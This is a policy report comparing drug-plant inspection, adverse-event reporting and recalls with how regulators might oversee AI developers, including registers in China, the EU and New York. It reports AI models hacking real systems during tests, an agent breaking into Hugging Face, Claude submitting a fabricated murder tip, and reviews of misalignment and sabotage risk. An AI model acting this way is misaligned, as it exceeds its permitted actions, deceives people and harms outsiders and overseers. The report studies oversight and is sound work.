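Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in the gradual approach. Congress could pass a drug law a year after the sulfanilamide deaths because the damage, though terrible, had stopped. A severe enough AI disaster might be hard to recover from, and they accept that there is a case for strict rules from the start for risks of that kind.

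## Inspection: how a register leads to a visit

If governments start with lighter rules, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, officials will at first know only what AI developers report about themselves. Drug regulators have the same problem with factories, so they send inspectors, and the FDA uses its register to know where to send them.

### From the list to the warning letter

The FDA's drug center starts with a catalog of the plants it may inspect, which had 4,743 entries in January 2024, according to GAO. The catalog is much shorter than the drug register because it covers only human drugs and leaves out sites such as blood banks. A computer model then ranks the plants by risk. By law, the FDA must consider how dangerous a plant's products are, whether they have been recalled, and when and how earlier inspections went when it sets the schedule (FDA's annual report lists the factors). The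 field office that employs the inspectors says how many visits it can manage, and plants near the bottom of the ranking usually wait. In fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, the FDA made about 1,700 inspections, and the catalog had about 4,200 plants.

The FDA calls these routine visits surveillance inspections. It also inspects plants before approving a drug, and "for cause" after a complaint or another sign of trouble. It can skip the pre-approval inspection if the plant has passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product. This went wrong when officials cleared Baxter's heparin supplier based on another factory's record.

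Suppose an inspector visits Marlow's plant in Dayton and finds that staff repeated failed purity tests until a batch passed. At the end of the visit, the inspector gives the managers a Form 483, which lists the problems, and Marlow replies in writing. The FDA then grades the inspection. "No action indicated" means the inspector found little or nothing wrong. "Voluntary action indicated" means the FDA leaves the company to correct the problems itself, and "official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the FDA to step in.

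In fiscal year 2019, 13 percent of drug inspections received the worst grade. The share reached 30 percent in 2021, although the number of inspections with that grade did not rise. The pandemic had stopped most routine visits, so a larger share of the remaining ones went to plants already under suspicion.

After a bad grade, the FDA can send a warning letter or put a foreign plant on an import alert, which lets border officials hold its products without examining each shipment. If Marlow had applied to sell a new drug from the Dayton plant, the FDA could also withhold approval until the company fixed the faults, as Mondaq's *Root Causes* explains. National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026) describes a foreign laboratory that received a warning letter this year for systematically destroying records and backdating documents. The laboratory tested drugs for other companies, so its faults also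 cast doubt on their products. The FDA also sends some letters without a visit. In June, it sent them to nine makers of products containing talc, based on their answers to its requests for records.

### The end of the two-year rule

The 1962 rule required inspectors to visit every registered American plant at least once every two years, regardless of risk. In 2012 Congress replaced it for drug plants with the risk-based schedule, which also covers foreign plants. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, said the agency could no longer visit plants every two years because of its focus on risk. She added that companies can't predict inspection dates as easily as before but should still expect a visit eventually.

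Outsiders could more easily hold the FDA to the old rule, since anyone with the records could count the missed visits. Under a risk-based schedule, they can't easily tell whether the FDA has left a plant alone for good reason or forgotten it. To guard against forgetting plants, the agency treats an inspection as mandatory for any plant it has never visited or has not visited in five years, according to GAO.

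Plants in that group accounted for 30 percent of planned surveillance inspections in fiscal year 2020, 49 percent in 2021 and more than 80 percent in 2022, according to the GAO figures in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*. That left few inspections to assign using the risk model. In 2024, the share of planned inspections at higher-risk plants rose for the first time since the pandemic began, partly because the FDA planned shorter inspections of some low-risk plants.

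| Fiscal year | Foreign drug inspections | Domestic drug inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

By 2023 foreign plants were again receiving 58 percent of inspections, matching their share of the catalog, but the total number of inspections was still 36 percent below 2019. Coverage also varied by country. The FDA made 212 inspections in India, which had 592 plants, and 90 in China, which had 487.

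In fiscal year 2025, FDA inspectors checked manufacturing standards at 2,740 American drug and device establishments, about 12 percent of those registered, and at 992 foreign ones, about 5 percent. In China they visited 218 of 6,553. These figures exclude other kinds of inspection. The agency also accepted 393 drug inspections by foreign regulators, which narrows the gap in coverage for Europe and Britain, but none of those took place in China or India.

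The FDA has struggled to keep enough inspectors. RAPS reports that vacancies among drug inspectors rose from 25 in November 2021 to 73 in 2023, then fell to 51 by mid-2024. GAO found that over nearly three years, the main pool of about 230 positions gained 105 inspectors and lost 105. Most of those who left took other jobs at the FDA, often for similar pay and less travel. One inspector's journey to China took 41 hours. In June 2024, seven of the nine inspector posts in the China office were empty, and more than a third of the main pool lacked the experience to inspect foreign plants alone.

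In March 2025 the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA staff. Two inspectors said the agency needed another 100 to 200 experienced investigators, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025). GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA had still not carried out GAO's advice on keeping inspectors.

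Food inspection is much further behind. A 2011 law set a target that rose to 19,200 foreign food inspections a year, and the FDA made 1,024 in 2025, according to HealthDay's *Summer's Produce Outbreaks Expose Gaps In FDA Oversight Of Imported Food* (2026). In the summer of 2026, the largest known American outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a gut infection, made 12,883 people ill. Investigators linked it to lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico, although Mexico's government says there is no clear evidence that the outbreak began there. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* reports that FDA inspectors found no violations on their last visit to the farm, in 2019. An FDA official told the Washington Post that inspection counts are a poor measure of the agency's oversight, because it also tests produce at the border and reviews importers' records.

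### Arriving without warning

American plants have long been subject to surprise visits, while foreign plants received up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of surprise inspections in India and China. It sent two inspectors on each visit for safety, although most earlier inspections had needed only one. On one early visit in India, the team found that the company had gone out of business. On two others, inspectors from another country's regulator were already there.

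The trial was meant to compare about 250 unannounced inspections with about 250 announced ones, and officials expected it to take several years. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand surprise visits to foreign plants without waiting for the final results. FDA officials argued that foreign firms had been able to prepare for inspections, yet inspectors still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States. The agency also planned to clarify the rules under which inspectors refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

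Miller and Zeta, both senior FDA officials, report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the share of inspections that were unannounced rose from 47 percent in fiscal year 2025 to 87 percent in the first part of 2026 at the agency's India office, and from 19 to 61 percent at its China office. They do not report what these visits found, so it is too early to say how much more inspectors discover when they arrive unannounced.

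The FDA is also testing one-day visits to lower-risk sites, and had completed about 46 by late April 2026. Inspectors note, among other things, where a site's operations differ from its registration. The agency can use these findings to improve its risk models (FDA press release), and could also use them to correct the register.

### Whether inspections find the right plants

An inspection is useful only if its result helps predict the quality of the plant's future products. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, using seven years of medical device records. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to DOTmed (2017). They used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a recall changes over time.

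Bad inspection results predicted later recalls, but results became unreliable as the same inspector kept returning to the same plant. Compared with an inspector's first visit, the risk of a later recall was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever grade the plant received. An inspector who knows a plant may look less carefully or trust its managers too much. Ball, Siemsen and Shah suggested rotating inspectors, which they estimated would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent.

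The estimate for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits because there were only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits, according to the online appendix. The FDA also doesn't assign inspectors at random, so if it tends to send the same person back to plants that worry it, some of the extra recalls would have happened anyway. Rotation is still inexpensive enough to try, although it is hard to arrange when few inspectors are qualified to work abroad.

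The choice of inspector may also affect the grade on a first visit. In 2024 the leaders of a House committee reviewed ten years of FDA inspections in India and China by inspectors who had each done at least ten there. Some inspectors found faults on all or nearly all of their visits and others almost never did, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. Some of this could reflect which plants each inspector visited, but differences this wide suggest that inspectors also applied different standards.

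None of this shows that inspections make products safer, which is harder to test. The FDA deliberately inspects riskier plants, so those plants would probably have more recalls than uninspected ones. An agency could learn more by inspecting some plants at random and comparing them with similar plants it did not inspect.

### What an inspector would examine at an AI developer

An inspector visiting Tern would spend most of the time reading records and checking them against the company's systems, as a bank examiner does, because Tern has no production line to inspect. The *Risk Report* (2026) for August, published by Anthropic, gives some idea of what those records contain. It covers Anthropic's models up to July 15 and includes sections on weight security, monitoring and internal use.

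Inspectors could use training logs to check the computing figure in a model's register entry and to see which behavior the developer rewarded. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading and, during a production run, had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior (behavior that conflicts with what the developer intends). Developers read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that has learned to please graders may produce reasoning that shows fewer of those signs than it should. Someone testing the finished model could easily miss this, but the training records would show it.

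Test results include full transcripts and scores. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. FDA inspections probably also help companies find problems they had missed, since managers who expect an inspector have a reason to check their own records first.

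Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which its AI model Claude reviewed. The search found no other case as serious. A government inspector would also have to use AI to review so many records. An inspector of Anthropic would have good reason to use another company's model, or to read a random sample by hand, because Claude might miss the same things in other Claude models' transcripts that Anthropic had missed.

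To check weight security, an inspector would ask for a list of every person and program able to copy the weights, compare it with the permissions in force, and look for unexplained copying in the access logs. The public cannot make these checks because publishing a detailed description of the defenses would help thieves.

Covering internal use requires a list of every model that Tern's staff can use, including those that customers never see. Anthropic has an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to sell. Mowshowitz's summary also mentions a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A register that covered only released models would not lead an inspector to Model 2 or to those agents.

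Monitoring records show whether a safeguard was switched on. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A list of Tern's safeguards would not reveal a gap like this. An inspector could find one by sampling conversations from each group of users and asking for the filter's record for each conversation.

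### What METR learned from unpublished material

The closest thing to an inspection of a frontier developer so far is METR's work with Anthropic, which began with documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. A later pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

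In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

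Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of Anthropic's report for their review. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can publish accurate information and still leave a better impression than the full record would. Even the internal report contained only what Anthropic had chosen to include, whereas an inspector could have picked the examples.

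For its next review, on the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, METR had wider access, including a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, though the data on internal models made that hard to believe.

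Anthropic controlled the terms of these reviews. It could veto or redact the October review, though it made no redactions and METR changed only minor wording and some methods. It could also redact unpublished information from the November review, and METR said some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were not made public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, so readers at least knew something was missing. The FDA, by contrast, can act against a firm that delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so its inspectors do not depend on an invitation.

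In October Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team the same access as its employees. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, when large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six is generous by the FDA's standards, since its main pool has roughly one inspector for every twenty plants in the drug catalog. But a drug plant repeats the same process every day, while Anthropic's search for break-ins alone covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. If Ball, Siemsen and Shah are right about repeat visits, Anthropic should not rely on METR indefinitely, and rotation would require several organizations with the necessary skills.

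### Access as a legal right

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest access powers of the laws described so far. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its technical documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can demand access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

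These powers cover most of what an inspector would want from Tern, although officials have to know what to ask for. The rules on general-purpose models do not let officials enter a developer's offices, so without the company's cooperation they could not check the written list of people with access to the weights against the settings on its computers. Because the rules apply to models on the European market, they might not cover a model that stays inside the company. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2, 2026, so it has no record comparable with the FDA's.

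California relies more on what companies disclose. Its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to describe those practices publicly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies' expertise while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

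The verification half is less developed. The law requires no outside audit and gives officials no right to visit a developer, so the state must judge a company's statements largely from other statements and from incident reports. Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They leave some basic choices to the officials who implement the law, such as how detailed a developer's published safety framework must be. Almost any conduct would satisfy a vague framework, so an inspector would have little to check.

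California would also be recruiting from a small group of experts. One of the report's writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, has joined Anthropic. Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, advised on the report and now works at OpenAI.

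## Monitoring after release: reports, tracing and recalls

A factory inspection lasts a few days, and a clinical trial may follow a few thousand patients for a year or two. Neither is likely to catch a harm that affects one patient in 50,000 or takes five years to appear. Regulators therefore keep monitoring products after they go on sale. To act on what they find, they have to link an injured patient to a particular product.

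### How regulators hear about harm

The oldest method is the adverse event report, which describes something bad that happened to a patient using a product, whether or not the product caused it. American doctors and patients may report drug reactions to the FDA, but companies must. A drug company has 15 days to pass on a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A device maker usually has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one.

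Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had looked for drug reactions directly and checked how many were reported. In the median study, 94 percent were not. GAO estimated in 1986 that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the share is probably higher today. Because reporting is so incomplete, analysts can use reports to spot a suspicious pattern but not to calculate how often a product does harm.

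Health records can supply a rate of harm because they also cover patients who were not harmed. The FDA's Sentinel system sends the same query to many insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return the totals. Since 2007, the agency has also been able to order a company to study a safety question after a drug is approved.

When a company confirms a fault in a product, the company usually carries out the recall itself, and the FDA assigns the recall one of three classes. Class I is the most serious, Class II means harm is probably temporary or reversible, and Class III means harm is unlikely. Lot numbers keep a recall small. Investigators traced the 2012 meningitis outbreak to three lots of steroid, so clinics could work out which patients to call.

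Identifiers only work if people record them, and many adverse event reports leave out the lot number. American insurance claims have generally recorded that a patient received an artificial hip but not which model, so Sentinel has been much more useful for studying drugs than implants.

### The hip implants that registries caught

In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup, through the 510(k) route. Its maker, DePuy, is part of Johnson & Johnson. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced DePuy's claim that the implant was similar to older products back through 95 devices and more than five decades. In some patients the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace the implant in a second operation, called a revision.

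Australia's national joint registry records the model used in almost every joint replacement and links it to any later revision surgery. By 2007 it had found that DePuy's ASR hips were being revised unusually often. DePuy withdrew them from Australia in December 2009. The registry for England and Wales then found that about 13 percent of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, when the acceptable rate under British guidance was 10 percent over ten years. DePuy recalled the implants worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had put in about 93,000.

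The fault affected more than one brand. In 2012, University of Bristol researchers analyzed about 402,000 hip replacements from the English and Welsh registry. Among younger women, 6.1 percent of large metal-on-metal hips needed revision within five years, compared with 1.6 percent of a common metal-on-plastic type.

A surgeon who saw two or three failures might have blamed bad luck, but the registries revealed the pattern because they recorded every operation and the model each patient received. The United States had no comparable registry. In 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run follow-up studies, and in 2016 it required premarket approval for all of these hips. Even in Australia, more than two years passed between the first warning and the withdrawal, because the registry could identify a bad implant but had no power to take it off the market.

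### Injury reports kept out of public view

The FDA publishes reports of problems with medical devices in a database that doctors and researchers search for early signs of trouble. From the late 1990s it also let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems to a separate, internal database. In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the internal database had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016.

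For example, the FDA's public database held 84 reports of surgical stapler problems for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions from that year were reported to its internal database. A surgeon who checked the public record would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the internal reporting program in 2019 and released its old files, covering 5.7 million incidents.

### What AI developers must report

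California and New York also exempt AI incident reports from public records law, promising anonymized yearly summaries instead. California's summaries begin in January 2027 under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's begin a year later under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Until then, the public has to rely on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI, for example, disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September 2026.

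The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
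| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | concludes that one has occurred, or has good reason to believe so | learns that its model was involved |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's usual deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, but the two states share a narrow definition of a reportable incident. New York won't enforce its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

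Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident". The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

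The definition failed its first prominent test when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents," according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their recommendations, announced in November, include broader incident reporting.

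Europe's rules also cover harms such as violations of rights and environmental damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS.

State laws in California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Oriel, the fictional open-weight developer with $300 million in revenue, would have to report but could not be fined under these laws if it didn't.

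### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, asked for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched "the description." The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

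Anthropic found the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Officers then located it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators (police account in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

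Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Neither state's law would have required a report. If they had, Anthropic's nine days to notify the police would have met California's deadline and missed New York's. But the tip had already gone unnoticed for 72 days, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay, because the deadlines run only from when the developer knows.

Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests also went unnoticed for months. The earliest known one happened in January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, but Anthropic did not start reviewing transcripts until July 23.

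AI developers have one advantage over drug companies, which cannot go back and observe each patient taking a drug. A developer that keeps transcripts can search every past conversation once it knows what to look for, as Anthropic did with 481 million of them. This works only if someone thinks to search. An expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

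OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, which would at least address detection. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to look for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would not cover a false tip on a public form, which neither gets past security nor exposes confidential information.

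The police could not have reported the incident themselves, because the name and contact fields on the tip form were blank and the message read as if a person had written it. Regulators could require AI agents to give the developer's name and the model's version number to the websites they use. The tip would then have shown its origin from the first day, though the police would still have needed a reason to check their spam folder.

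### Tracing one dangerous answer

Suppose a hospital pharmacist in Ohio asks DoseDesk, a dosing assistant, how much of a heart drug to give a child. The answer is ten times too high. The pharmacist notices and complains to a regulator. Calder, a fictional software company, built DoseDesk on a model from Tern.

If there is a register, the official who gets the complaint looks up DoseDesk and finds that it runs on Tern's March snapshot. The official calls Tern's emergency contact, and Tern's engineers ask several versions the same question. The March snapshot makes the mistake and the January one doesn't, so the March retraining introduced the fault. The register lists 60 other products built on the March snapshot, seven of which give medical advice. It also shows that Pell trained a small model on the March snapshot's answers, so Pell's model may have learned the same mistake. By evening,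 officials have warned the seven companies and Pell, and Tern has moved its customers back to the January version.

The register does not list private copies, so it omits the version of the March snapshot that a hospital in Texas fine-tuned for its own staff. Tern has to use its customer records to find the hospital.

Without a register, the official starts with a brand name. Calder takes two days to reply that DoseDesk uses "Tern's chatbot," which Calder buys through a cloud company. Tern retrained the model in March, keeping the chatbot's name, and retrained it again in May. Its engineers test the current version, get the right dose and close the case. Calder adds a warning to its own product. The other seven companies hear nothing, and Tern doesn't have the names of some of them because they bought access through the cloud company.

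A report filed in California or New York might not prevent this. Both laws list four items for the reporting form: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The model's version is not listed, although officials could ask for it.

The laws also would not require Tern to report the wrong dose. Even if the child had died, a single death from bad advice would probably not count as a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. If DoseDesk were a medical device, Calder would have to tell the FDA. Otherwise, the error would be reported in the United States only if someone chose to complain.

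### Withdrawing a hosted model and an open-weight one

Tern could withdraw the March snapshot in minutes because its customers never had a copy. Their questions go to computers that Tern controls, so engineers only have to send them to a different set of weights. Governments can use the same central control. According to CSIS, a federal directive in June 2026 blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models. The directive could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights.

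If the cloud company hosts its own copy of Tern's model, it has to switch that off too. A sudden withdrawal can do harm, since hospitals may have come to rely on DoseDesk. Baxter's last heparin recall waited until another manufacturer could cover the shortfall. Returning to an older version avoids most of this harm, if the developer has kept one that doesn't have a worse fault.

Now suppose Oriel had published the faulty model as an open-weight download. Oriel can delete the file from its website and ask sharing platforms to do the same. But everyone who downloaded the model has a full copy that runs on their own computer without contacting Oriel, which may not know who they are. Some have already fine-tuned it and posted the result under another name. Unlike recalled tablets, which patients use up or throw away, the weights don't expire, and people can keep copying them after the recall.

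A register would still help with honest users. Officials could use it to find companies that sell products built on Oriel's model and hosting companies that run it for customers, all of which would want a corrected version. The register could do nothing about someone who had downloaded the model because it was good at breaking into computer systems, since that person would have no reason to replace it.

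State legislators largely gave up on compulsory shutdown after Newsom's 2024 veto of a California bill that included it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) now proposes that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that developers have independently verified plans for carrying one out. Tern could comply with such an order the same day. An order to Oriel would be fully effective only before it publishes its weights.

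## AI registration rules in China, the European Union and New York

The register that officials used to trace DoseDesk's wrong dose is fictional, but governments have built or planned parts of one like it. China has required companies to file algorithms with regulators since 2022 and chatbots since 2023. European Union rules call for a database of risky AI systems and separate notices about the most powerful models. New York will start a list of the largest developers on January 1, 2027. The US government proposed a reporting rule in 2024 and dropped it in 2025.

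### Filing a chatbot in China

Chinese regulators call their procedure *bei'an*, or filing for the record, which sounds like registration. It first applied to AI through rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The rules cover software that generates content, personalizes feeds, ranks or filters results, or makes dispatch decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023 the filing duty spread to tools that produce synthetic text, voices and images, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them.

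In August 2023, interim measures added a second filing for generative AI services offered to the public in China. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result a "dual filing" requirement. A company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and its generative AI service through the regulator's provincial office.

A company launching a chatbot in China starts by assessing its own service. Under a national technical standard published in 2024, it samples its training data for illegal material and tests the model with a bank of questions, including some that the model must refuse to answer. It then tells the national regulator's provincial office about the model's origin, training data and capabilities, and how the company controls its output. Once the national regulator completes the filing, the company receives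 a number, which it must show prominently with the model's name in the product or on its details page. App stores check a service's compliance before they list it.

A business that builds an app on a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter procedure. It registers the app with the local office, which mainly needs to know who runs the app, which model it calls and how the operator handles safety. According to *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") by 朱 and 吕 (2026), writing prompts or connecting the model to a library of documents usually doesn't require a full filing, but hosting an unfiled open-weight model under the company's own name usually does, and so may retraining a filed model until it is in effect a new one.

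The rules set no figure for how much retraining that takes. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 advise companies to consider whether the weights or abilities have changed and who controls the result. Europe's one-third rule for modified models is easier to apply, but the Chinese approach could catch a change that takes little compute and still transforms a model. It also deals with part of the open-weight problem, because the company that hosts the model for the Chinese public has to file, wherever the weights came from.

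The interim measures do not cover research or tools that a company keeps for its own staff. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train an extremely capable model and use it internally for a year without filing it as a service.

For services that reach the public, the full filing works like a license. A covered company must submit evidence before release, and officials can take down a service that has not filed. How often they refuse an application is unclear. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice covering September and October, counts completed filings but not refused or abandoned ones, so it does not show how hard the assessment is to pass.

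By October 31, 2026, companies in China had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps that use filed models. The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily, and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). One company may file several services, so these totals are not counts of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

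### What Chinese officials have done with the filings

Many businesses assumed that they had nothing to file if their supplier had already filed the model. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product on that assumption. Local officials disagreed during an inspection and made the company correct the omission.

In April 2026 the national regulator began a campaign against abuses of AI apps and made missing filings a priority of its first stage. That stage dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, but the total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many had failed to file.

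The pace of filing is a better guide to the campaign's effect. Companies completed about 30 service filings a month from January to April 2026 and about 63 a month from May to October. Over the same periods, app registrations rose from about 24 a month to 71. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because Chinese companies were launching AI products quickly. But app registrations rose faster than service filings, which would be expected if businesses that relied on a supplier's filing had just learned that the rules applied to them too.

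The police have also inspected services that had already filed or registered. On December 6, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported that more than 60 percent of the firms it inspected had problems with how they sourced, labeled or used training data. More than 200 services had not carried out China's compulsory cybersecurity grading scheme. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its data labelers to suppliers it did not oversee, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026).

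The bureau's published findings do not give the number of firms inspected, so the 60 percent figure is hard to generalize from. The police may also have already suspected these firms. Even so, the inspections are the clearest case so far of officials examining AI companies that had come forward to file. They also suggest that the filing process misses many problems. The bureau found that most operators had concentrated on preventing unacceptable model output, which the pre-release tests reward, and had weaker control over what happened to data and outputs afterward. Some model interfaces lacked strict identity checks or limits on use.

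The bureau warned companies that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

China added another register, for technology exports, on October 16, 2026. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from 朱 and 吕's law firm, JT&N, explains that companies must register before they transfer any of 40 listed technologies abroad, 23 of them in AI. Licensing model weights to a foreign user counts as a transfer. The requirement is temporary and mainly lets the government see what is leaving the country. A draft export catalog would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, which exporters would need a license to transfer under existing law. One trigger in the draft is a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Officials also propose easier treatment for open-source releases, but the details aren't final.

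### Europe's database of high-risk systems

One of the two filing duties in the EU's AI Act covers AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, which the act calls high-risk. The company providing such a system must enter itself and the system in an EU database before selling it. No official approves the entry, so this is registration rather than licensing.

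Most of the database is meant to be public. Under the European Union's *Article 49, EU AI Act*, systems for policing and migration go in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead.

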